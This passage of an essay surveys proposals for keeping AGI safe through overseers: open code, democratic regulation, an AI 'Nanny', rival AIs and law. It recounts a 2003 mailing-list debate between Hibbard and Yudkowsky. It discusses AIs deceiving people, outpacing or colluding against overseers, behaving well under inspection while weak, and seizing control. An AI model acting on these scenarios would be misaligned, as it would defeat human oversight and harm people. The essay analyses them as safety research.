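# Trusting human overseers and institutions to keep AGI safe

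## Which AGI safety schemes rely on people, and what do they ask of them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for keeping such systems safe, distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which reaches that level only in a particular domain such as chess or arithmetic. One way to keep an AGI safe would be to give it good goals and prove, before it has any power, that those goals will stay good. Several people trying to build AGI, and some who only theorised about it, doubted that anyone could prove this. They proposed to rely instead on open code, rivalry among many systems, law and an informed public.

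Each structural scheme for AGI safety leaves some job to an overseer, a person or body that watches, judges or restrains an AGI or its makers. The overseer may be a programmer reading code, a regulator, a court or the electorate. Critics object that these schemes only move the need for trust from the machine to the overseers. How far this objection applies depends on what job each scheme leaves to which overseer.

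### Friendly AI and the speed of takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for an AGI designed to have goals that reliably benefit humanity. The case for needing one is that a powerful system indifferent to people could do them great harm while pursuing an innocuous goal, because gaining resources and continuing to run usually help a system reach its goal, whatever it is. Even approximately good goals may not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay Yudkowsky's example of an AGI that has most human values but does not value novelty, and so might fill a solar system with minds that live through one highly satisfying experience over and over. The Friendly AI thesis is therefore that safety has to come from the AGI's goals, and that the designers have to get them right before it grows powerful.

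How long people would have to correct a mistake depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. In a soft takeoff, AGIs outgrow people slowly enough that people can keep dealing with them along the way. In a hard takeoff, as Sotala and Yampolskiy define it, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. An earlier definition by Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel set the limit at months. A hard takeoff might happen because hardware is cheap enough to run thousands of copies of a finished AGI at once, because AGIs design faster computers, or because an AGI improves its own software and each improvement speeds up the next.

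A takeoff may also begin soft and turn hard. Suppose people still do a fraction *h* of the work of developing AI, and machines do the rest in negligible time. Development then runs at most 1/*h* times as fast as it would with people alone (Amdahl's law). When *h* falls from 1 to 0.5, the speed only doubles, which looks manageable. When *h* falls to 0.01, the speed is a hundred times what it was at the start. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the early stage could create a false sense of security. This matters for structural schemes because nearly all of them assume a period in which people can notice that something is wrong and act.

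### Open code and an informed public

*Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008) applies the principal–agent problem from economics to the people who design AI and to the officials and executives who control the resources for it. An agent, such as a legislator acting for voters or an executive acting for shareholders, may serve himself, and the people he acts for often cannot see enough of what he does to stop him. Superhuman AI will affect everyone, so in Hibbard's view the people who design and fund it represent all of humanity whether they like it or not, and the stakes are high enough to make the temptation to corruption intense. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents. The standard protection against a corrupt agent is transparency, and for AI, he argued, that includes an open-source design.

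Hibbard wanted openness to guard against error as well as corruption. Yudkowsky hoped for a design that could be proved to stay friendly however much the system evolved. Shane Legg had published an argument that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he wanted only to prove that the AI's intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought this reply failed because intentions need a physical implementation, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. His objection seems a little hasty, since a proof could assume that the hardware works as specified, and engineers find such conditional proofs useful. But his practical conclusion does not depend on the objection. Without a proof, the next best safeguard is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. Even a proof might contain mistakes, and publishing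 it would help other people find them.

Malicious and incompetent people can read published code too. Hibbard replied that benign and competent people must out-compete them, and that "good guy" AIs must then prevent the "bad guy" ones. He expected the winners to come from liberal democracies, where good policy depends on informed and engaged citizens, so he said the primary need was to create a broad public movement. Scientists would advise the government through bodies such as the U.S. National Academies. The government would write the law and, with more technological resources than any other institution, win the race to superhuman AI with an open design. Hibbard assumed there would be time for all this. He expected progress to be gradual up to the human level, with voice interfaces and household robots getting the public thinking, and he thought years or even decades might pass before the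 explosive phase.

This is a long list of things for people to do well. Hibbard was alert to the difficulty, at least where elites are concerned. He rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, whose secrets arguably do more good locked away. The elites who hold those secrets have reason not to use the weapons, because use would destroy productive capacity and cost them their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power, and it could use the same AI to stop anyone else from building one. He was equally sharp with the Singularity Institute, whose leader wanted strict constraints on AI design while expressing, according to Hibbard, contempt for politics. If government did not enforce the constraints, who would? (The two men had been at odds over governments since 2003.)

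His evidence that openness brings out the best in people is weaker. It comes from his own open-source visualisation programs, beginning with Vis5D in 1989, whose users and developers surprised him with their generosity. He called this evidence anecdotal. It also may not carry over to AI, because nobody stood to gain much by betraying the Vis5D community, while his argument about AI starts from how much there is to gain.

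Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, share Hibbard's preference for open code but very little of his confidence in government. They were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and aimed to improve the odds of a Friendly AGI, which they did not believe anyone could guarantee. They describe their preference for open development as only an intuition, based first on strong scepticism about self-appointed elites who say they know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". A closed group can lose control of its own leadership, an outside power can overrun it, or a member can defect for money or after a quarrel. Open code also attracts more criticism than closed code, in line with Linus's law, the programmers' maxim that with enough eyes on the code all bugs are shallow. Goertzel and Pitt admit that terrorists might copy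 an open project and use it for destruction. They note that terrorist groups have so far made little use of dangerous published knowledge, apparently because their members can seldom turn published science into working systems, but say that nobody can estimate how far this protection extends.

Several of Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations give people a continuing part in the AGI's development. Teachers should instruct it in ethics at each stage of its growth, and it must see them follow their own principles in a variety of situations, or the rules it learns will conflict with the behavior it sees. When the AGI begins to rewrite itself, it should do so slowly and in constant consultation with humans and other AGIs, and its designers must build in the motivation to consult. Goertzel and Pitt also want members of the public with deeply opposed views to work through future scenarios together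 until they reach a blend of values that each side can accept. The AGI's top-level goals would be drawn from that blend. They concede that short posts and like-minded online groups make such agreement harder.

Goertzel and Pitt also recommend a community of AGIs with roughly similar ethics, in which the others can correct a member that goes astray. This scheme relies on people mainly at the beginning, because someone has to make the shared ethics good. The community works better if its members can inspect one another's thinking, which favours designs that store knowledge in explicit form, but most AGI researchers doubted that fully explicit designs would ever lead to AGI. Goertzel and Pitt say the main weakness is that the others may be unable to respond if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics shift.

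Goertzel and Pitt's paper mostly treats governments as unable to stop AGI. They argue that before a striking demonstration, or "AGI Sputnik moment", early AGI work will look just like useful narrow AI, and they could find no test precise enough for a law to separate the two. They also expect that Wall Street firms, which have influence over the US government, will not give up AI trading systems, and that the military will not give up its planning software. After a Sputnik moment, the benefits will be too obvious for a ban to succeed, and any country that abstains will give an advantage to those that don't. An AGI project, unlike a nuclear test, need not leave physical traces that foreign states can observe from a distance. A failed ban might be worse than none, since it would push the work towards states that care less about ethics. Most of these arguments apply to a ban rather than to milder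 measures, such as requiring developers to disclose their work or admit inspectors. Still, a regulator who cannot define AGI or detect hidden projects would have trouble enforcing any rule. The structural schemes also rely on different people. Hibbard's needs the state as enforcer, while Goertzel and Pitt's relies on developers and the networked public, largely because they expect the state to fail.

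### The AGI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel considered a far less permissive scheme, a limited AI guardian. He thought halting technology was impractical, expected ever smaller groups to become capable of ever greater destruction, and doubted that people could keep monitoring the danger by themselves. He also judged that a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a superhuman system that stays Friendly as it rewrites itself. The guardian would be temporary because he considered a permanent constraint on technology undesirable.

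The AGI Nanny, as he and Pitt later called it, would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its fixed goals would include preventing technologies that threaten its task and helping to abolish disease and scarcity. They would also strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and inhibit it from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI, and he hoped that people would have worked out how to build one safely by then.

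The Nanny scheme requires trustworthy people to install the machine, and it also requires the right goals, as Friendly AI does, though for a less ambitious machine. Goertzel saw two ways for the Nanny to take charge. Some party could install it without permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now. He found both conceivable and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders grasped the risk. His paper with Pitt a year later still lists "how would the AGI Nanny come to power, in an ethical way?" among the practical obstacles. The cooperative route is also in tension with that paper's case against bans, which rests on how slowly and unreliably states reach agreements.

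Goertzel considered the objection that the builders might hide an override in the Nanny so that it obeyed only them. He replied that builders suspected of this would risk being captured and tortured for the password, and that an open, international, democratic development process would make the trick less likely. The risk of capture would deter the builders only if others came to suspect them before the Nanny was running, because afterwards its robots would protect whoever held the password. The second reply relies on participants in the process to watch the builders, but leaves open who would keep the process honest. Elsewhere in the article, Goertzel argues that power corrupts because of human psychology, not because of a general law of intelligent systems, which offers some reassurance about the Nanny but none about the people who write its goals.

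### Rival machines

David Brin, a science-fiction writer and essayist, proposes dividing power among rival AIs. His *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* argues that thousands of years of preaching never restrained the worst human predators, and that modern societies did somewhat better once they allowed rivals to expose and restrain one another. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and finds it at work in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He concludes that anyone who fears an AI too clever to control should want more AIs, equally clever, each with an interest in preventing any other from taking over. A commentary at the Foresight Institute credits Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* as an earlier and influential source for this kind of idea.

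Brin's scheme requires AIs that are independent of one another, roughly equal in power, and given incentives to hold each other to account, which he calls "a difficult situation to set up". In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) adds that the strongest AIs must become distinct individuals, because systems controlled by a single corporation or politburo cannot be rivals. AIs that expose a rival's faults should earn memory, processor space or other real resources. Those that grow while behaving benevolently should be allowed to reproduce by dividing into smaller entities, so that the competition stays fair. His Wired article from the same year, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, adds that each AI needs a true name and an address in the physical world. Brin wants AIs to watch each other because, he argues, soon only an AI will be quick enough to catch another AI cheating or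 lying.

Brin's scheme still relies on people. Somebody has to grant or withhold the processor space, verify the names and addresses, and break up an AI that has grown too large. When a reader told Brin that competitive games need rules and referees, he agreed "at all levels" and left the rule-making to politics. He also hopes that people will keep some leverage as allies who are slow and dull but have resources that could tip the balance between rival AIs. If one AI deceived them, a competing AI would have to tell them. Brin admits that this sounds iffy. People would have to distinguish honest warnings from self-interested ones when both come from minds they cannot follow. Whether mutual checking can work at all under such conditions is a separate question.

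### Law and property

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that it hardly matters what AGIs want, so long as they keep the law. He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant looks for a place where he can prosper without being robbed or killed, rather than studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson argues, people should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because capable robots make productive partners. Later, when people have few skills left to sell, they will be like pensioners who retire abroad on their savings, and they will need robots that respect property. Hanson thinks people can have a long and comfortable future if the robots keep the peace with them under the same law the robots use to keep the peace among themselves.

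The argument depends mainly on this last condition. If robots rely on property law among themselves, an exception for human property might unsettle the law for all of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy, reporting the argument, point out that young people could in principle band together and take the wealth of the old, but don't. They are still unconvinced, because AGIs could leave people's property rights formally intact and ruin them anyway, by manipulating them into repeated bad trades or selling them addictive products. Gains from trade also don't protect a party whose work no longer pays for its keep. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a response to Hanson on the forum LessWrong by a writer he had partly won over, sets out the initial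 worry as a calculation. Creatures able to take a human's property would seem to gain by it whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of anything the human could produce with it. Law can raise the cost of stealing, but it has to do so for beings far more capable than the people who first wrote the law.

Under Hanson's scheme, legislators and courts must therefore create a law that robots and people both accept, and have it working before the robots could ignore it. After that, the robots enforce it. A reader's comment on his post adds a requirement he had not stressed, that the law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power, since a single dominant AGI would have no peers with whom it needed to keep the peace.

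The schemes differ considerably in whom they put on watch and in what goes wrong when the watch fails.

| Scheme | Overseer | What the overseer must do | What happens if the overseer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard: open-source AI under democratic law | Independent programmers, voters, democratic governments | Find flaws in the design; stay informed; make and enforce law; reach superhuman AI first | A self-serving elite, or a malicious group with the published code, gets there first |
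| Goertzel and Pitt: open-source AGI | Developers, the AGI's teachers, the networked public | Criticise the code; teach by example; take part in each stage of self-improvement | Flaws survive, or the AGI changes itself in ways nobody has examined |
| Goertzel and Pitt: community of AGIs | The AGIs, and the people who shape their shared ethics | Inspect one another and correct a member that goes astray | One member outgrows the rest and acts on different values |
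| Goertzel: AGI Nanny | Its builders and the governments that install it | Write the agreed goals and leave out any secret override | A few people control worldwide surveillance and robots, or nobody can correct a mistaken goal |
| Brin: reciprocal accountability | Rival AIs, with people as rule-makers and allies | Expose cheating; keep the rivals independent and roughly equal | One AI, or several in collusion, dominates everyone else |
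| Hanson: law and property | Legislators and courts, later the AGIs themselves | Settle disputes and protect property under a law both sides accept | AGIs take what people own, or trick them out of it |

### The relocation objection

In premises, the objection runs as follows.

1. When an AGI or its makers become dangerous, a structural scheme keeps people safe only if overseers detect the danger, want to stop it and are able to stop it in time.
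2. Nothing in the scheme guarantees that overseers will detect the danger, that they will want to stop it, or that they will be able to.
3. Therefore the scheme presupposes a solution to a human problem, the problem of getting reliable overseers, and does not itself supply one.

The advocates already accept most of the second premise. Goertzel and Pitt say that none of their nine strategies gives any guarantee, Hibbard expects intense temptation, and Brin calls cheating a law of nature. Any real disagreement is about the conclusion and how much it should worry anyone.

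Overseers can misuse AGI, be captured or be outpaced, and these failures need different remedies. Misuse means that overseers or controllers use AGI for their own ends, against the people they are meant to serve, as with Hibbard's selfish elite or a Nanny with a hidden override. Captured overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee, though they may mean no harm. A regulator who depends on an AI company for information, or a legislator who depends on it for money, can come to see the danger as the company sees it. Even honest and independent overseers can be outpaced, when systems act, improve or deceive faster than the overseers can understand and respond. There are already small examples with narrow AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of systems doing harm before a human supervisor can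 react. Overseers who are fast and expert enough to keep up can still be captured.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that schemes for integrating AGIs into society need strong enforcement to keep unsafe AGIs from acquiring power. In their view, even a soft takeoff would eventually produce AGIs too powerful for people or narrow AI to police, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs with good values, and anyone who could build those would already have solved the original problem. These schemes would then presuppose trustworthy machines, as well as the trustworthy people that the relocation objection concerns. Brin's scheme requires both, since it needs honest AIs to report dishonest ones and honest referees to reward those reports.

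People who raise the relocation objection do not always make clear how much they think it proves. The strong version is that structural schemes gain nothing, because whatever danger they remove from the machine returns in the overseers. The weak version is that the schemes still require some trust in people, and that an advocate owes some justification for that trust. The numbered argument supports only the weak version. It shows that overseers may fail, but fallible overseers can still be useful, just as fallible auditors can make a company safer.

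A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for the strong form to hold. Let *p* be the chance that an unproven AGI becomes dangerous, *q* the chance that overseers then catch it and stop it, and *m* the added chance that the overseers cause a comparable disaster with the powers the scheme gives them. Without the scheme, the risk is *p*. With it, the risk is roughly *p*(1 − *q*) + *m*, so the scheme helps whenever *pq* exceeds *m*. It gains nothing only if the overseers almost never succeed or do about as much harm as they prevent. The weak form requires only that *q* be below 1 or *m* above zero, which nobody disputes.

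The weak form still matters because *q* is a product. Overseers must detect the danger, then want to stop it, then be able to. If each step has a 90% chance of going right given the ones before it (an invented and generous figure), all three go right about 73% of the time, and more than a quarter of the dangers get through. With most technologies, people could learn from those failures and try again, but after a hard takeoff they could not. The calculation also holds *p* fixed, which favors open-source schemes, since publishing the code gives more people access to it and may raise the chance that somebody builds something dangerous.

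The Friendly AI programme also relies on people to some extent. They have to check the proof, confirm that the machine matches it, and refrain from adding a goal of their own at the last moment.

The schemes differ in whether *m* or *q* needs more justification. For the AGI Nanny it is mostly *m*, because the scheme concentrates surveillance and force in one system, and a single dishonest group of builders could seize both. For Hibbard's scheme it is more *q*, because no one reader of the code has much power to abuse, but a great many people must pay attention for years and governments must act on what they find. Hanson's pensioners need *q* to stay high long after they have lost any means of raising it.

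## How did the dispute over trusting governments with AGI begin?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a technical plan for a Friendly AI, followed by a chapter on policy. Yudkowsky rated regulation and relinquishment (deciding never to develop the technology) negatively. He favored selective support, which meant putting money and effort into the projects one would like to see succeed. He expected that if anyone got Congress to enforce rules on AI, the final rules would be "completely unworkable".

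Yudkowsky thought legislators would enforce whichever guidelines sounded most plausible to them. Nearly all the proposals he had heard were for commands that an AI could never break or remove, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. He considered this approach mistaken because once an AI wants to be rid of its commands, its makers have already lost. He also expected people who think in terms of restraint to see features he thought essential, such as the AI's ability to modify itself, as loopholes to close.

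Even a law based on the right theory would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could check fairly easily whether a self-replicating device encrypts its own blueprint, as a set of nanotechnology guidelines recommended, but not whether programmers had been honest with themselves while teaching an AI its values. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring modular code (code in separate, self-contained parts). Programmers who don't understand the idea would write code that only looks modular. He did not believe any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and be verifiable by a court.

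Yudkowsky relied on a selection effect, in which the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to manage Friendliness. He thought a review board would help only if it were more competent than some leading project, and only if the benefit of reviewing that project outweighed the disruption to all the others. But the same chapter gives a reason to doubt that the selection effect would last. More computing power makes AI easier to build but doesn't obviously make it easier to build safely. Eventually people could build an AI with much less insight than they would need to make it Friendly, and the leading project might then be the richest one. Yudkowsky accepted that safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers had adopted a workable theory of Friendliness.

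### The exchange of May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who would later argue for open-source AI under democratic law, posted an attack on this position to two mailing lists. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the neglect of politics by the Singularity Institute (SIAI) a fundamental error. He argued that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But they would publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire, or a government would seize the ideas, as had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, so the owners of those computers would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement, backing regulation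 and an agency to monitor AI development, could make the owners choose otherwise.

Hibbard named governments among the likely builders of selfish AIs, but he also relied on government to restrain the builders. The public movement was supposed to resolve this conflict, since elected governments behave better when voters insist. That makes voters the final overseers, so the argument depends on how closely they pay attention.

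He also made a more technical complaint that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky conceded that his theory was incomplete. He denied that any guidelines could force Friendliness on people who opposed it, and thought it would be hard to get right even with their wholehearted cooperation.

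Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard had warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals, and Yudkowsky added that the good intentions and competence of governments shouldn't be trusted either. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, so the danger is that someone will do it by accident. He also argued that "there is nothing to fight over" in the choice of an AI's values, and that people who fight over them are fighting over who gets to commit suicide. He reasoned that anyone who can give an AI whatever values he likes can also give it values that represent humanity fairly, while anyone who can't will get an AI that does something he never meant, and will die with everyone else.

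This shows that a competent designer could choose fair values, but not that he would. Yudkowsky claimed that a person able to master so deep an art would hardly use it for something "small and mean". He gave little support for this, and plenty of brilliant people have worked for bad governments. A project's owners also don't need the skill themselves, because, as Hibbard had argued, they can hire people who have it. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger as a claim about which problem comes first. If nobody yet knows how to give an AI any values reliably, a law that settles whose values it should have would not protect anyone.

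Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all. Three were that there would be no hard takeoff, that giving an AI a morality is easy, and that government workers can tell from a design whether it is safe. Hibbard (2003) replied on 11 May that he had never said safe AI was easy or that regulation was certain to work, but that without a successful political movement "unsafe AI is a sure thing". He answered the point about government workers by citing nuclear power, where people expect officials to check designs, and where Americans had decided through democratic politics to stop building new plants.

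The comparison with nuclear power supports his argument less than he supposed. Engineers know what a reactor accident is and what causes one, so inspectors know what to measure, but in 2003 nobody could measure an AI's goals that way. The public's rejection of new nuclear plants is a better precedent, because voters can reject a technology without understanding its design.

### Takeoff speed

On 23 May, in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted three days later, Goertzel suggested that the two sides disagreed mostly about how AGI would take off. He thought regulation and careful peer review might matter if people approached AGI gradually, but would help little if one radical insight set off rapid self-improvement in a single system, which was the case the institute had in mind. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", somewhere between the two, and did not find that reassuring.

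His diagnosis fits the messages well. Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard that he did not worry about programs that have large social effects but can't rapidly improve themselves, and that he might leave those to ordinary politics. Hibbard counted on a long gradual phase and expected even the first intelligent machines to be decades away. He thought researchers had made no real progress on connecting a machine's words and plans to experience of the world, and that even a very intelligent machine would need long experience before it could make fine judgements of value. He doubted that anyone could hide such a machine for long in an open society with many whistle-blowers.

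The success of a regulation depends on the speed of takeoff only if the regulation starts late. If a limit on large computers is in force before anyone builds an AGI, the speed of the takeoff afterwards doesn't affect whether the limit holds. Hibbard wanted to wait because he thought regulation would do more harm than good while researchers were still far from real intelligence. He also expected no serious political demand for it until machines began to surprise people. His plan could therefore work only if the gap between the first breakthrough and the takeoff was long enough for a legislature to act, and his only evidence that it would be was his own forecast.

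### Naming one regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met. He asked them to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard (2003) quoted the challenge in his reply of 29 May and said he supported regulation because unsafe AI was very likely without it. He did not claim to know how to regulate AI, and he had no experience in politics or law enforcement.

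Hibbard had put the chance of disaster without regulation close to 100%. If he was right, a bad law could do little further harm, because the risk cannot exceed 100%. The worst possible law would add only five percentage points to a 95% risk, but it could double a 50% risk. The argument that there is little to lose therefore depends on Hibbard's very pessimistic estimate, for which he gave reasons but no calculation. The estimate also does not show that regulation would lower the risk, and Yudkowsky expected rules from Congress to fail too.

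Hibbard tried to draft a regulation anyway. Under it, any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, the quantity it learns to increase. Experts in human behavior would train an algorithm to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would supply the value. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10^15, with exemptions for learning programs that need more power but could never become intelligent.

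He proposed a strict and a milder version of enforcement. Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. The milder version would also let the government license outside projects and place inspectors in their design teams, whom the designers would have to convince that their designs complied. In both versions, the National Academies would oversee the review of designs. Because chips are common but chip factories are few, the government could have manufacturers build a check into every powerful chip. The chip would detect when it was running in a large cluster on a tightly connected problem, and would stop working unless it had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among outlaw designers, and treaties would set up an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

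If Yudkowsky's account of his earlier conversations is right, no one had answered the challenge in this much detail before. Hibbard also listed ways his proposal might fail. For example, a project might reach human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of his limit.

Yudkowsky objected that a drug that produced euphoria would satisfy the happiness rule, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He warned that the rule would appear to work until the AI had the physical ability to replace people with mannequins. In his last message of the exchange, on 30 May, Hibbard (2003) answered that a truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and useful work. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll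 and a tape recording.

Hibbard's reply confuses knowing what people value with having it as a goal. The AI in his draft learns to increase whatever the recognition algorithm scores as happiness. With a better model of the world, it would know more exactly both what makes people flourish and what raises the score, but it would still act to raise the score. Yudkowsky's objection also raises a serious problem for inspection, because a system that behaves well while it is weak would pass every test the inspectors gave it.

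Still, the objection defeats only the clause about happiness. The limit on computing power, the chip controls, the licences and the inspectors do not depend on it. Yudkowsky himself had told Hibbard on 10 May that large computers were dangerous because people who did not understand what they were doing might use them to produce AI by brute force. He also said in passing that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture, which he thought always fatal. This comes close to answering his own challenge, although he did not say how anyone would enforce the ban. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would bring safety only by eliminating intelligence.

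Yudkowsky (2003) took the draft as evidence about democracy in general. His message survives on Hibbard's site as an excerpt, so an opponent chose which parts to keep. In it he wrote that democracy gives people an illusion of infallibility and that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". He thought that people who feel the voters are behind them don't have enough humility towards nature to survive the arrival of superhuman AI, and that Hibbard had just shown this by proposing a rule that would kill everyone.

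One man wrote the draft within three days and said professionals would have to refine it, so it is weak evidence of what Congress would pass after hearings. Legislatures also regulate many things their members don't understand by delegating the work to agencies and expert bodies. But legislators still have to decide which experts to believe, and they will do that badly if they don't know how little they know. Delegation therefore answers only part of the charge, and the rest applies to any confident group, including a research institute. Hibbard replied that everyone would have to decide for themselves whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

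### Trusting the builders

A small team that wants to build a Friendly AI without government oversight is also asking people to trust it. Hibbard had already reacted to what he saw as contempt for the public among the institute's defenders. Samantha Atkins (2003), for example, wrote to the list on 21 May that the vast majority of Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. Hibbard said that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people have always brought misery when they gained power, and he compared the debate with his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The comparison is rather harsh, and poor knowledge of geography does not settle much either way. Voters would have to choose, and if necessary remove, the people who supervise the AI's designers, not design the AI themselves.

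Yudkowsky assured Hibbard that the institute was a nonprofit and that he himself was not for sale at any price. No outsider could check the second claim, and it covered only one member of a team. In his 2001 policy chapter, he had warned that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a way to run society. He was arguing against putting his theory into law, but the warning also applies to a private group whose machine would decide everyone's future.

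Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to decide what Friendliness is. In 2001, he had asked who he was to decide it and answered, "Absolutely nobody!" *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a procedure to take that choice away from them. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds one, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would make this sort of correction for all of humanity on far harder questions. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

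Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, although by the end of his revisions he doubted whether all such rules belonged in the starting program. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. If people's extrapolated wish were not to have such a machine, the system would replace itself with something else or switch itself off.

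The programmers would therefore write a procedure for finding out what is good instead of deciding it themselves. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" and thought they deserved no larger vote than anyone else. The public would still have to trust the team to be honest and competent, but would no longer have to trust it to be morally wise.

People would still have to trust the programmers to be honest and competent. Yudkowsky pointed out that the programmers choose the starting point, because nobody can ask what humanity wants without first defining how to ask, and that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. The team might adjust the program for years before it took over rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had written to Hibbard that if a young AI had to act in the world in the meantime, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with the power to veto, because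 he would trust a programmer more than an infant AI. The team would also have to run the program it had promised rather than another.

A team that cheated would be hard to catch. The AI might reach conclusions that people would accept only after long education, so when it did something they hated, they could not easily tell whether it understood more than they did or somebody had altered the code. Yudkowsky saw this danger in human politics. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too eager to interfere in others' lives in the name of helping them. He thought machines call for different precautions, but people would have to build the machine. The obvious precaution against those people is outside inspection, and he had argued in 2001 that inspection could not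 verify the parts that matter.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, credited the new theory with dropping the undefined words but repeated his political objection. He read Yudkowsky as advising people to ignore politics over the design of AI and support the institute, which could work only if the institute built AI first. Hibbard could not imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the U.S. Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did, he argued, the American government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, whom the government had treated this way in 1977 after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. Hibbard also doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would ever converge, and argued that an AI that shut itself down for lack of agreement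 would not stop other groups from building theirs.

The last point is the most damaging, because even an honest team that stopped at the right moment would protect nobody from a less careful rival. The Davida case is less clear, because officials there already knew what codes were worth to them, and Hibbard adds that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress such work. Still, the institute had to choose between letting outsiders check its project, which might attract a government that wanted to seize it, and keeping the project secret, which would leave outsiders with only the team's word.

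Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky directly whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. The same day, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the forthcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation. James Hughes (2006), whom he had suggested as a speaker, agreed that discussions of superintelligence gave regulation too little attention.

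Goertzel and Pitt made the counter-charge from the other political direction. They trusted governments little more than Yudkowsky did, but they also distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones, and that distrust applies to a closed Friendly AI team as much as to a ministry. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel also questioned the reason for trusting such a team. He said that the institute's view of the danger went far beyond the claim that AGI might threaten human existence, and that he had found no clear logical argument for that view, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. People who must rely on a small group because the alternative is disaster can reasonably ask to see the argument for expecting disaster.

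### From Congress to elites in general

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to Goertzel's AGI Nanny because making a safe one would require most of what a Friendly AI requires. The objection makes sense, since a mistake in the Nanny's fixed goals could be as irreversible as a mistake in a Friendly AI. Goertzel can still reply that the Nanny doesn't involve unlimited self-improvement, which may be the hardest part of building a Friendly AI.

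Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that the enforcers would eventually have to be AGIs with good values, so their argument similarly relies on AGI itself. Both arguments leave open who would keep order before such AGIs exist.

Within ten years of the mailing-list exchange, the question had widened from Congress to the people who run governments and large companies everywhere. It was now whether they would handle the arrival of human-level AI well enough without special efforts by people like Yudkowsky. The optimistic argument has three premises.

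1. Visible signs will come before human-level AI.
2. If elites see such signs, they will take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, the measures will be good enough.

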